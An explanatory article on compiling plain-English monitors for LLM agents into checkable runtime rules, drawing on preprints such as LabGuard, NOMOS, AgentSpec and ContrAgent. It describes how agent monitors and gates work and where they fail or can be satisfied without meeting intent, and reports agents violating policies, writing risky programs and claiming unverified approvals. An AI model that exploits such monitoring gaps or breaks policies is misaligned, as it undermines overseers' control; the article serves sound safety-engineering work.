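# Compiling natural-language monitors for LLM agents into checkable rules

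## Agents, traces and runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is software that watches another program as it runs and raises an alarm when the program or its environment departs from what the designers expected. Computer scientists built monitors for conventional software long before language models could act on their own. They now also attach them to LLM agents, which are large language models that work on a task over many steps by calling tools (a database query, a payment function, a web search) and reading the results. People usually start by describing the monitor they want in a sentence of English, which conventional software cannot execute. Compilation translates that sentence into a form that software can run on the record of what the agent did. A language model can do this translation quickly, but someone still has to check which of the resulting monitors work.

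### What an agent does and what its trace records

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and everything that has happened so far, and produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. If it requests a call, ordinary software around the model carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats.

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to copy its customer tables to a new database overnight. The agent lists the tables, counts the rows in each, copies them in batches, compares the counts at the end and reports success. This plan works only if no one edits the source tables during the copy, a condition that nobody wrote into the task. If an employee corrects a customer's address in a batch that the agent has already copied, the row counts still match and every call returns without an error, but the new database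 holds the old address.

The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the observations it received. For software to read it, each entry, or event, needs some structure. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a preprint on monitoring agents across different frameworks, Ferrando (2026) gives every event an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and a body of data. For the copying agent, one event might hold the request to read a batch of rows and the next the database's reply. According to Barke and Murali (2026) in *Agents as Software*, the information accumulated by any given moment includes the user's constraints, tool replies, retrieved documents, permissions, resources already spent and failed actions. The trace may also contain the model's own text, which deserves less trust than the rest. As Ferrando points out, a model's statement that someone approved an action is not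 evidence of approval.

Whoever sets up the logging decides what counts as an event, which limits what any monitor using the log can check. Barke and Murali imagine a log that records only the reading and sending of email. An agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then replies satisfies the rule about replying to what it has read, because the log doesn't record the leak. Similarly, a trace that holds only the copying agent's own calls may contain no sign of the colleague's correction.

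### From a signal to a response

Barke and Murali also work through a refund example that shows how the parts of a monitor operate. An agent looks up order 4821, and the monitor records that the customer has not yet shipped the item back. The agent then looks up the return policy and requests a refund of 127. Before the refund tool runs, the monitor checks the return status and blocks the call because the status is "not_shipped" instead of the required "received". The agent changes its plan and asks for confirmation of the return.

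The return status is a *signal*, a value that software can read at run time. "The return status equals received" is a *predicate*, a statement about signals that is true or false at a given step. The procedure that reads the signal and evaluates the predicate is a *check*, and its result is a *verdict*: satisfied, violated, not applicable or unknown. A *monitor* is a check plus its scope (here, refund calls), any thresholds, and the response to a violation (here, blocking the call). An *alarm* is a monitor's report of a violation.

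Authors define "monitor" differently. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026), a preprint on agents that write and improve their own programs, uses the word for any mechanism that turns the findings of checks into an alarm, which calls the agent back to investigate and revise its program. The preprint separates verdicts from alarms. At each step a check is confirmed, contradicted or neither, and the monitor raises an alarm only once some check has been contradicted at least three times and more often than it has been confirmed.

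A monitor that lacks the verdict "unknown" will mislead. For example, a condition might require that nobody edit the source tables during a nightly copy. If no edit has occurred halfway through the night, it would be wrong to call the condition satisfied or violated, because an edit could still occur but might not. Leucker and Schallhart therefore ask for at least three truth values. Their two maxims are that a monitor should not report true or false while some continuation of the run could change the verdict, and that it should report one as soon as no continuation could. The copying condition therefore stays unknown until an edit violates it or the copy ends without one, which satisfies it.

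A monitor's possible responses also depend on when it runs. *Soteria* (2026), a preprint on agents with verified plans, describes a monitor that keeps the trace as a list of completed tool calls. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor adds a tentative entry with the arguments and no result, evaluates the safety conditions on the extended trace, and blocks the call if any condition fails. Once an approved call has run, the monitor fills in the result and evaluates the conditions that depend on it. At the end of the task, it checks obligations that the agent had to meet at some point. This design requires a monitor that can hold a call back. Ferrando observes that a monitor notified only of calls already under way can escalate or try to repair the damage, but cannot prevent those calls. An offline monitor, which works on traces recorded earlier, can only inform people about finished runs.

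### Assumptions and rules from outside

An assumption is a condition that a plan relies on and that may turn out false during the run. If it does, the task may fail even if the agent has broken no rule. A policy or safety limit is a constraint that someone else imposes on the agent, and it applies whether or not the task depends on it. For example, an agent can exceed a spending limit and still complete its task.

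Work on robots shows why this second case is so easy to overlook. *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, by Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, considers drones whose flight plans come with a formal guarantee that the drone will achieve its goal if the assumptions about the real world hold. Once an assumption fails, the guarantee is satisfied whether or not the drone achieves its goal, so the user cannot tell whether the mission succeeded. If the assumptions and the goal both fail, the paper calls this a silent mission failure.

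One of their missions is a search over several zones in which each picture must cover its whole zone, so the drone must fly nearly level and close to its target while the camera works. The monitor checks that, at every instant between the command to take a picture and the camera's reply, roll and pitch stay under 0.0523 radians (about three degrees) and the drone is near the right spot. Without the monitor, a drone that tilts at the wrong moment takes its picture and flies on, leaving part of the zone unsearched. The copied database with the old address is the same kind of failure.

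Rules from outside have the practical advantage of usually being written down already. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on laboratory robots, starts from safety manuals and similar texts. One rule, about hydrochloric acid, reads "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." The system turns it into a structured record that lists the two substances, the actions concerned (pour, transfer, mix), the condition that the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance, a severity, and a response (block). A compiler then uses the record to build a monitor, which consists of a check function, a scope that defines when the monitor is active, parameters, the severity and the response. Assumptions are more often left unstated in a plan, so someone has to identify them first. Cao and colleagues' instructions to their agents suggest looking at what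 actions cost and achieve, how fast things move, and "what stays unaffected". The copying agent's assumption belongs to the last group.

After that step, both kinds of sentence can be compiled in the same way. "Nobody edits the source during the copy" and "never combine these two chemicals" each need signals, a predicate, a scope and a response, and the software evaluates both predicates in the same way. The responses tend to differ, though. A monitor can keep the robot from mixing acid and bleach by blocking its next action, but blocking the copying agent's next action does not undo an edit that a colleague has already made. A monitor on an assumption will therefore more often have to send the agent back to check again or replan.

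### Why compile at all

An LLM judge is a language model that is given the trace and the English sentence and asked whether the condition was met. This needs no compilation, but the model has to read the trace again for each check, and the trace grows with every step. Checking after every tool call in an overnight job with thousands of them takes thousands of model calls, each over a longer text than the last unless someone trims the trace.

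A compiled check takes very little time to run by comparison. The preprint *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that its monitors ran in microseconds in tests on simulated missions, excluding model inference and network time. A compiled check with a fixed procedure also gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same trace, so an engineer can run a new check on last month's traces and see what it would have done. An LLM judge may give a different verdict when it reads the same trace again, and changing the model may change its verdicts even if the rule stays the same.

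The third reason is that people can read a compiled check. Cao and colleagues value programs written by agents partly because people can see, test and change their conditions. Some monitors stay readable even while they run. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), another preprint, writes conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, such as "approval comes before refund". After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula to state what the rest of the run must still satisfy. A person can read the rewritten formula, and the system can also add it to the agent's next prompt as a warning.

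A compiled check can still be wrong. If the sentence was mistranslated, the check will repeat the mistake on every run. Cao and colleagues found that checks agents wrote for their own programs missed half or more of the failures in four of five task domains. Some conditions are also hard to compile. Barke and Murali mention "rotten food" as a predicate in a cooking agent's rules, and a fallible model may have to decide whether food is rotten even if the rest of the rule is carefully formalised.

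### Where the idea comes from

Runtime verification checks whether a single run of a system satisfies a stated property, whereas older methods try to prove something about all possible runs. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues trace the field's name and community to a workshop founded in 2001. They divide the work into three steps: specify the behaviour, generate a monitor from the specification, and connect the monitor to the system. They warn that a specification in an ambiguous language, such as English, may not make clear which property it describes. Leucker and Schallhart noted early on that proofs about a system may rest on assumptions about its environment, and that these should be checked at runtime. The 2022 drone work checked such assumptions in flight, and the monitor's predictions could make the drone retry a location, skip it, or abort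 and land.

For most of this history, a human expert did the first step, translating everyday requirements into temporal logic. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, calls this work labour-intensive and error-prone, and credits Cohen and Peled with showing that a language model could build monitors from plain English. One of their papers, *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, splits the job into small prompts that turn a sentence into a formula about the past, then a syntax tree, then monitor code, and finally tests. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early Gemini. On 30 difficult sentences, GPT-3.5 with a description of the logic and no worked examples got 10% of the formulas right, and a version fine-tuned on 570 pairs got 30%. Because these models are old, little can be inferred from the results about current ones.

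*Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompted monitor for agents that is now of historical interest. The monitor used GPT-3.5 as a judge to score the actions of AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, from 0 to 100 for safety, and stopped the run when a score fell below a threshold. When tested on ordinary actions mixed with hand-written unsafe or off-task ones, it caught 98.3% of the unsafe or off-task actions. About 18% of its alarms were false.

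Research on agents has since grown quickly, but the evidence is thin. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies in the preprint *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on agents. They gave seven of the field's nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty.

### A first draft and what it lacks

In the customer-table example, someone at the company asks for a monitor on the overnight copy. The first draft is "watch for unusual changes and be careful".

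A usable monitor should have four properties. No single published rubric appears to list them under these names, but the underlying requirements recur throughout the work on monitoring. A monitor is *observable* if software can read every signal the monitor needs during the run. It is *parameterised* if the objects, period and limits it applies to are explicit values that someone can set. It is *actionable* if an alarm leads to a definite response that the agent or a person can carry out. It is *calibrated* if its author set its threshold knowing how often it raises an alarm in normal runs and how often it misses real failures.

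The draft fails on every count. "Unusual changes" doesn't specify a signal, so a programmer could not tell whether to read edit times, row counts or something else. The draft doesn't name the customer tables, say which of the two databases it means, or say when to start and stop watching. "Be careful" doesn't tell the agent what to do when it finds a change, such as stop, copy the table again or wake an administrator. The draft also doesn't define how unusual a change has to be. The copy itself writes rows to the new database all night, so a monitor that treated those writes as unusual would raise alerts constantly, and one loose enough to ignore them might also miss a corrected address.

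## How an LLM turns an assumption into a check

Turning the draft "watch for unusual changes and be careful" into a monitor takes several steps. Someone first has to work out what the copying agent relies on and reduce each finding to a single condition. They then write that condition into an intermediate representation, a structured record with fixed fields, and link its words to existing signals and tools. A program then either generates the running check from the finished record or reports that it cannot. Language models can do much of this work, but few systems use them for every step. Most start from rules that people have already written down, and some have a model judge each condition instead of generating a check. The evidence comes almost entirely from preprints.

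### Collecting the assumptions

In this step, an LLM reads material that describes the work, such as the task, the agent's plan, policy documents or reports of earlier failures, and writes a list of sentences. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour et al., 2026) describes a system that carries out plans written in English and uses GPT-4o to write such a list for one task at a time. In one example, the system has to find an hour on Monday when Michelle, Steven and Jerry can meet, given their existing appointments. Before the first step of the plan, GPT-4o receives the task and this instance of it, and writes down every constraint that a solution must not violate. Its instructions ask for the stated requirements and "implicit but necessary constraints/assumptions", and tell it to leave out goals such as finding the best slot. A good list for the meeting would include the working day from 9:00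 to 17:00, everyone's appointments, and unstated requirements, for instance that the hour must be unbroken.

A list can draw on other material too. The ContrAgent system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) takes its rules from written requirements, policy documents and recorded traces.

An assumption that nobody lists gets no monitor, and no later step can add it back. A list can also fill up with true but useless statements. Cao and colleagues warn the agents in their experiments that an assumption "that is never contradicted in a changed game tells you nothing". For the copying agent, "the source database is reachable" is a poor candidate because the agent's calls return errors anyway if the database is unreachable. "Nobody edits the source during the copy" is a good candidate because such edits produce no error.

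### Splitting them into single conditions

A sentence on the list may contain several conditions, and a single verdict would not show which had failed. Srivastava and colleagues therefore tell the model to break up any requirement that contains "and", "or" or more than one clause, until each item states one thing. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) similarly splits the operating policy of a voice assistant for cars into rules with one condition and one remedy each.

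Splitting a rule into separate constraints can change its meaning. Splitting at "and" is safe, since both parts must hold either way. But suppose a shop grants refunds to customers who have a receipt or a manager's approval. If the model turns this into two constraints, the monitor will require both and block refunds that the shop allows.

"Nobody edits the source during the copy" contains at least four conditions: nobody changes a row, adds one, deletes one or alters the columns. The agent's final row count usually reveals added or deleted rows but not changed ones, so changed rows need a separate monitor. If the colleague corrects the address before the agent reads that batch, the new database gets the correct address, so the monitor should check that nobody changes a row after the agent has copied it.

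RunAgent leaves its constraints in English. After each step, GPT-4o decides which constraints the step could violate and whether it commits to anything, as choosing a slot does but listing free hours doesn't. One call then writes a paragraph on whether the step breaks a given constraint, and another reduces the paragraph to yes or no. Srivastava and colleagues use two calls because a single call sometimes reported a violation that its own reasoning contradicted. After a violation, the system repeats the step with the reasons attached. If the step keeps failing, a fallback call carries it out and the run continues without checking the result, so a constraint that the agent repeatedly fails to meet is not enforced.

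On calendar problems like the one above, RunAgent matched the reference answer exactly in 81.1% of cases, and in 75.4% with constraint checking switched off. GPT-4o alone reached 58.3%, so most of the improvement must come from other parts of the system. The scoring was also rough, since the researchers found that 51 of the 188 answers that did not match the reference were correct. On trip planning, RunAgent scored 14.7% and GPT-4o alone scored 3.1%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 34.8% without RunAgent. These models are old by now, and only the calendar test isolates the effect of checking constraints.

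### Filling the record

A compiler needs more structure than a list of English sentences. LabGuard, Yang and colleagues' system for laboratory robots, uses a record with six fields, (*t*, *S*, *p*, *T*, *v*, *i*). The constraint type *t* is one of 15, including chemical incompatibility, temperature and the order of steps. *S* is the set of substances or other objects, *p* is the predicate, *T* is the set of actions the constraint covers, *v* is the severity, and *i* is the intervention, such as logging, modifying or blocking an action.

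The model has to infer some of what goes in these fields. The rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, for example, mentions only sodium hypochlorite, so the model has to get hydrochloric acid from the context. It also has to translate "during operations" into specific actions and choose a severity, which the rule doesn't specify.

To do this, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which they call the grounder. They started with 203 rules from laboratory manuals, official hazard statements, a chemical safety reference and their own experts, and expanded these to 812 examples by rewording them. Five annotators reviewed each rule and its record and decided by majority vote. Training then made the model more likely to write the annotators' record when given a rule. A hybrid version adds hand-written patterns for recognising substances, because a record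 with an unrecognised substance does not compile.

Filling in the record also requires choosing one meaning wherever the sentence is ambiguous. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from a company, compiles customer-service policies into a gate, software that allows or blocks each tool call. Its airline policy requires the user's confirmation before the agent makes certain changes, but doesn't specify whether one "yes" can cover a whole batch that the agent has announced. An agent without the gate violated the policy in 66.3% of its calls that changed something if each change needs its own "yes", and in 36.8% if one "yes" covers the batch. Whoever wrote the policy may never have considered the question, and a model filling in the record will choose an answer without flagging the choice.

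Blank fields are easier to deal with. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Armesto and Kolb (2026) argue that a typed record's value lies in making unresolved fields visible. In their example, a user asks to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved, and the record's entry for a missing new meeting time is "ask". A form would likewise make it obvious that the copying draft lacks a scope and a threshold, which is easy to overlook in a sentence.

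### Linking words to signals and tools

The words in a record have to refer to things that the software can read or do. Bouchekir and colleagues give the model the real names and arguments of the car's functions for this purpose. One sentence in their policy requires the assistant, when it switches on the air conditioning, to close all windows that are open more than 20%. The model first records which action triggers the rule. A second pass then fills in five items:

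- the function that reads the window positions
- a pattern that matches the position field of each window
- the comparison "greater than"
- the threshold, 20
- the call that closes a given window

When the windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10 percent open, the software evaluates the rule and produces two calls, one for the driver's window and one for the front passenger's. *ActGov* (2026) applies a similar restriction when a model writes security rules. The prompt lists the available tools and their arguments, and every rule must compile into a deterministic predicate over a fixed set of facts.

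A link can fail because the signal doesn't exist, or because the record attaches a condition to the wrong tool. Among the 79 candidate rules that Yu and colleagues' model extracted from the airline policy, eight depended on an argument that the relevant tool doesn't take. The precondition of such a rule can never be met, so the rule would block the tool permanently.

Some systems wait until the agent is running to link a rule's inputs to what the agent writes. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a language model writes a Python policy function from a plain-language request, such as a ban on emailing addresses outside the company. When the agent acts, another model call extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text. The prompt for that call includes an example email to "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson", and the expected output contains dona@example.com, an address that appears nowhere in the text.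 A check on company addresses would then approve or block the email based on a guess, even if the Python function had been carefully verified.

For the copying agent, suppose that the source database stores the time of each row's last edit. The trace records when the agent read each batch. A usable signal is then the number of copied rows that were last edited after the agent read their batch. The database and trace clocks have to agree, and a table without edit times needs a different signal. With this signal added, the draft becomes the following record.

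| Field | Words in the draft | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | "changes" | Number of copied rows that someone edited in the source after the agent read their batch |
| Scope | none | Customer tables in the source database, from the first batch until the agent reports the result |
| Condition | "unusual" | The number does not exceed the threshold |
| Threshold | none | Open |
| Response | "be careful" | Hold back the report of success, copy the edited rows again and repeat the check |

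The obvious threshold, zero, may be wrong. If another nightly job writes a last-login date into the customer tables, it would set off an alarm every night. Choosing the threshold requires knowing how many such edits happen on an ordinary night.

### Generating the check or rejecting the record

LabGuard's compiler turns a record into a monitor with five parts, (*f*, *φ*, *θ*, *v*, *i*). The compiler uses the constraint type to select the check function *f* from a library that programmers wrote in advance. The scope *φ* is true when the robot's proposed action is in the set *T*. The parameters *θ* are the substances, numerical limits or spatial bounds that the compiler takes from *S* and *p*. The compiler copies the severity *v* and intervention mode *i* from the record unchanged.

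For the rule on hydrochloric acid, the type "chemical incompatibility" selects the function for material compatibility. When the robot proposes to pour, the scope test is true and the function looks up what the destination container already holds. If either substance is on the other's list of incompatible substances, the monitor blocks the action. The software can only catch pairs that someone has entered in the lists, because it does not simulate chemistry.

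Records can fail at two points. Before compilation, software checks that the required fields are present, that categories come from the permitted lists, that every substance is in the registry, and that the predicate has a form the compiler accepts. The compiler then looks for an implemented monitor that fits. A rule about the heat released by a reaction could be well formed and still fail here, because the library has no function for tracking exothermic reactions. LabGuard rejects such a record rather than approximating it.

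Yu and colleagues found that a record can also be well formed and use only real tools, yet still be unworkable. From the sentence "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation", their model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no user could have authenticated. The compiler fixes this by removing tools that can satisfy a rule's precondition from the set that the rule guards. Similar tests remove confirmation requirements from tools that only read data, and reject rules whose precondition nothing in the system can satisfy.

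The compiler reduced 79 candidates for the airline policy to 10 rules, and 53 for a retail policy to 5. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates, because the compiler runs the extraction five times and keeps what a majority of the runs agree on. But the tests also repaired or rejected 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail ones. A larger, frontier model still produced six candidates, out of 91, that depended on an argument their tool lacks.

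None of these tests can show whether the rule means the same thing as the original sentence. In a trial with a telecom policy, the sentence "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time they should be sent. The rule passed every structural test. Yu and colleagues discovered the error by replaying old transcripts, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

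When a compiler rejects a rule, someone needs to know that the rule is not being enforced. Yu and colleagues' compiler reports every repair and rejection. When Bouchekir and colleagues' software cannot validate the arguments of a remedy, it keeps the rule as non-executable advice. A strict compiler would currently reject the record for the copying agent because its threshold is blank. Once someone supplies a threshold, the generated check can count the edited rows after each batch and return "violated" if the count exceeds it, or "unknown" if the database does not respond.

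### How well LabGuard's translation works

Yang and colleagues tested the grounder on each of four rule sources, each time using a version that had not seen that source in training. They compared it with hand-written text patterns and with models they had not fine-tuned. The table gives averages. The scope score (F1, out of 100) combines the share of the right actions that the model found with the share of its choices that were right. The last two columns come from simulated laboratory runs with the compiled monitors.

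| What filled in the records | Scope score | Predicates exactly right | Runs with an unsafe event | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 58.7 | 15.8% | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 62.4 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, not fine-tuned | 68.9 | 16.3% | 32.4% | 8.7% |
| LabGuard's hybrid | 79.4 | 23.1% | 23.8% | 6.2% |

According to the preprint's abstract, unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% "after monitor compilation". Both figures come from runs with monitors. The runs differ in which model filled in the records, so the drop does not measure the effect of adding monitors, though the wording suggests it does. The baseline model, Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, is weak, since simple text patterns led to fewer unsafe events. Compared with those patterns, the improvement is about ten points, with standard deviations of six to nine points across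 the four sources.

Fewer than a quarter of the predicates were exactly right. When the researchers instead withheld the nine rules on hydrochloric acid, 57.2% were exactly right. An unfamiliar writing style may therefore reduce accuracy more than an unfamiliar chemical does, though nine rules is a very small sample.

A second test replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. Monitors compiled from the annotators' own records caught 54 of the 70. Those from the fine-tuned model caught 41, and those from text patterns caught 34. The hybrid did no better than fine-tuning alone. Of the 29 unsafe scenarios that the fine-tuned model's monitors missed, 13 were missed because of translation errors. The other 16 needed kinds of monitor that the library doesn't contain, so even a perfect translation would have missed them.

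The replay also suggests that the predicate field matters less than one might expect. When training and test rules were drawn at random from the same sources, the hybrid's predicates scored 87.5 for similarity to the annotators' versions. On unseen sources they scored 20.4 (36.7 in another of the preprint's tables), yet the share of unsafe scenarios caught fell only from 58.6% to 58.2%. Yang and colleagues say this is because, once the system knows when a rule applies, the library function and the substance lists supply most of the rest. That works for hazards that programmers anticipated. But there is no ready-made function for the copying agent's condition, which compares edit times with reading times, so an error in the predicate would matter much more.

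In live simulation, the monitors intervened in at most 0.5% of control steps, and average task success rose on all 14 tasks, slightly on some and substantially on others. The safety layer itself logged the violations in these runs, so they can't be compared with unmonitored runs. In a separate pouring test designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. A filter on the robot's joints and speed cut them to 0.9 on its own, using fixed limits that were not compiled from text. No experiment used a physical robot.

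### What the model does and what ordinary software does

LabGuard uses its language model to fill in the record, but not in any later step. Yu and colleagues also limit the model to one of four passes. Ordinary software splits the policy into clauses, the model proposes rules, and software then tests them and writes out the ones that succeed. RunAgent, by contrast, uses a model to derive the constraints, choose the relevant ones and judge them.

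If a model makes a mistake while filling in a record, a person reading ten rules has a fair chance of finding it before the agent starts, but nobody can review a model's run-time verdicts in advance. Run-time verdicts also slow the agent down. Yu and colleagues rebuilt *PolicyGuard* (2026), which compiles policies into checklists but has a model apply them to the dialogue, and average running time rose by 74%. Their own gate makes no model calls and accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims.

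*Compile, Then Page* (2026) uses a language model to execute the program instead of to compile it. The compiler needs no model because the operating procedures it starts from already have the structure of a dependency tree. People can read the compiled program, but the verdicts still depend on the model, which decides whether each condition holds.

Yu and colleagues scored the gate's results on the airline and retail policies with a separate set of hand-written rules, because using the compiled rules would have been circular. With the gate, the share of violations among calls that changed something fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline agent also made only a third as many such calls, since the gate refused 226 attempts. Even so, the share of airline tasks it completed on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though this rise and a small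 drop in retail could both be due to chance. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiled rules did not cover.

Deterministic software applied those rules exactly as written, so their gaps remained. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses logic rules to control agents' tools, warns that deterministic rules are not necessarily correct and that a policy can be executable but incomplete. ContrAgent addresses part of the problem by translating each compiled formula back into English so that a person can compare it with what the rule's author meant, which a schema check cannot do.

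## The languages in which compiled checks are written

Compilers for agent monitors produce four main kinds of output: rules that pair a trigger with a condition and a response, formulas in temporal logic, ordinary program code, and narrow questions for a language model. LabGuard largely avoids choosing among them because its programmers wrote the check functions in advance. A system that must handle unanticipated conditions needs a language to write them in, and some mistakes are easier to make in one language than another. The rule "no refund before approval" is simple enough to write in any of the four.

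### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a small language for rules of this kind. The trigger can be the agent's request for a particular tool, a change in the environment or the end of the task. When it occurs, software evaluates a list of predicates. If all of them are true, it carries out the response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, have a language model reconsider the action, or run some other action chosen in advance. The refund rule would look like this:

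```
rule @refund_needs_approval
trigger Refund
check !approved_earlier
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The `check` line describes the violation, so whoever translates the English sentence has to negate the requirement. Without the exclamation mark, the rule would block every approved refund and allow unapproved ones. Yu and colleagues' compiler made a similar mistake when it reversed a telecom rule.

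The language has no word for "before", so `approved_earlier` refers to a Python function that takes the user's instruction and the trace so far and searches for the approval. The rule is easy to read partly because this search, which is the hardest part of the check, is in another file.

Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written by hand from descriptions of the risks. In one test, they gave a coding agent 30 examples of each of 25 kinds of risky instruction. The agent refused some and wrote 422 programs for the rest. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's figure of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's programs lacked the flaw the instruction asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.

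In a test with household tasks, the agent completed none of the hazardous ones when the rules were active, compared with up to 79% in one category without them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules taken from earlier work on self-driving cars prevented the violation in all eight traffic scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

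The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. The prompt contained the agent's tools, three example rules with their Python functions and, for the coding and household agents, a tenth of the risky scenarios. On the remaining scenarios, o1's rules stopped 87.26% of the risky programs. Its driving rules, written without example scenarios, prevented five of the eight violations. o1 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

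For the household (or "embodied") agent, the paper gives the rules o1 wrote a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of alarms that were justified, and recall the share of unsafe cases that the rules caught. But the paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would make it the recall. The rules missed about 4% of unsafe tasks if that description is right, and about 29% if the recall figure has its usual meaning. Anyone citing the result as evidence that models write reliable rules would need to know which is correct.

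### Temporal logic

Temporal logic has operators for order, so the refund rule needs no hidden search function:

(¬refund **U** approved) ∨ **G** ¬refund

Here ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", **U** means "until" and **G** means "always". The formula is true if either no refund happens until an approval does, or no refund happens at all. The second half is needed because "until" requires the approval to come at some point. Without it, a session in which a customer only asks about opening hours would end as a violation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* contains both versions, one in a table of example properties and the other in a worked example about refunds. The same English sentence could easily describe either.

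ContrAgent, the system in that preprint, turns a sentence into a running check in three steps. A language model first translates the sentence into a template with blanks, such as "(¬*A* **U** *B*) ∨ **G** ¬*A*". Ordinary software then fills the blanks from a fixed list of predicates. Finally, the formula is compiled into a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. The refund rule needs three states.

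| Current state | After a refund | After an approval | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Violated | Approved | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The automaton stores only its current state, so a check late in a long run takes no longer than an early one. With 38 to 65 contracts loaded, ContrAgent's median time to check a call was about a tenth of a millisecond.

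The predicates can still be wrong. ContrAgent's list includes `Call`, which is true when the agent calls a given tool, and `OutHas`, which is true when the tool's result matches a pattern. If the formula uses `Call(approve)`, the agent satisfies it by asking for approval, even if the manager says no. Replacing that predicate with `OutHas(approve, "granted")` keeps the formula's structure but requires the result to match "granted".

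A ContrAgent contract contains two formulas, an assumption and a guarantee, and each compiles to its own automaton. The assumption describes what the environment must supply, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service. The guarantee describes what the agent must do under that condition, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. If the assumption fails permanently, the agent is no longer responsible under the contract, and ContrAgent reports the environment as the source of the failure. If the guarantee fails while the assumption can still hold, ContrAgent reports the agent as the source.

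For the overnight copy, the assumption would be "nobody edits a row after the agent has copied it", and the guarantee could be "report success only if the row counts match". If a colleague edited a copied row, that would then appear as a failed assumption. Checking the guarantee alone would not reveal the problem. The drones in Gorostiaga and colleagues' work could fail silently in the same way.

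### Rewriting the formula after each event

Although ContrAgent's contracts correspond to automata, the software does not build the automata in full while the agent runs. It keeps the formula and rewrites it after every event, a technique called progression. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* uses the same technique and sets out its rules. At each step, the monitor first determines which predicates are true. It then replaces every predicate that concerns the present with "true" or "false", and carries the rest forward:

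- "Always *p*" becomes "*p* now, and always *p* afterwards".
- "Eventually *p*" becomes "*p* now, or eventually *p* afterwards".
- "*p* until *q*" becomes "*q* now, or else *p* now and '*p* until *q*' afterwards".

In symbols, with σ for the set of predicates that are true at the current step, the rule for "until" is:

prg(*p* **U** *q*, σ) = prg(*q*, σ) ∨ (prg(*p*, σ) ∧ (*p* **U** *q*))

Suppose that an agent looks up order 4821, obtains a manager's approval and then issues the refund.

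| Step | Event | "Until" half becomes | "Always" half becomes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order lookup | ¬refund **U** approved | **G** ¬refund | The original formula |
| 2 | Approval | True | **G** ¬refund | True |
| 3 | Refund | – | – | True |

At step 1 there is neither an approval nor a refund, so nothing changes. At step 2 the approval makes the "until" half true. The two halves are joined by "or", so the whole formula is now true and no later event can make it false. If the agent had requested the refund at step 2 instead, both halves would have become false, and a monitor that can intercept calls would have blocked it. The monitor also stores each step that changes the formula, so someone who receives an alarm can find the event that caused it.

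Progression can report a violation late, because some formulas become impossible to satisfy before the rewriting reduces them to "false". According to earlier work that the researchers cite, this seldom happens with real specifications. Mistakes about what to do after a verdict seem more likely to cause problems than late verdicts.

In the example, the formula stays true for the rest of the session, so one approval would also cover refunds on every other order unless the monitor tracks the rule separately for each order. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* also describes a variant that restores the original formula after each final verdict so that it can count repeated violations. For the refund rule, this variant would restore the formula right after the approval and then treat the approved refund at step 3 as a violation. This error would not occur if "approved" were a lasting fact about the order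 rather than a single event, but the formula doesn't show which its author meant.

Blocked calls cause a related problem. Ferrando considers a formula that forbids unapproved requests, with a monitor that counts every attempt, even a blocked one. After one unapproved attempt, the formula remains violated, so software that blocks calls whenever the formula is violated will also refuse approved requests. ContrAgent avoids this by removing blocked calls from the trace it monitors. Ferrando notes that restoring the formula after every rejection would be a poor general solution because it can erase an earlier approval that still counts.

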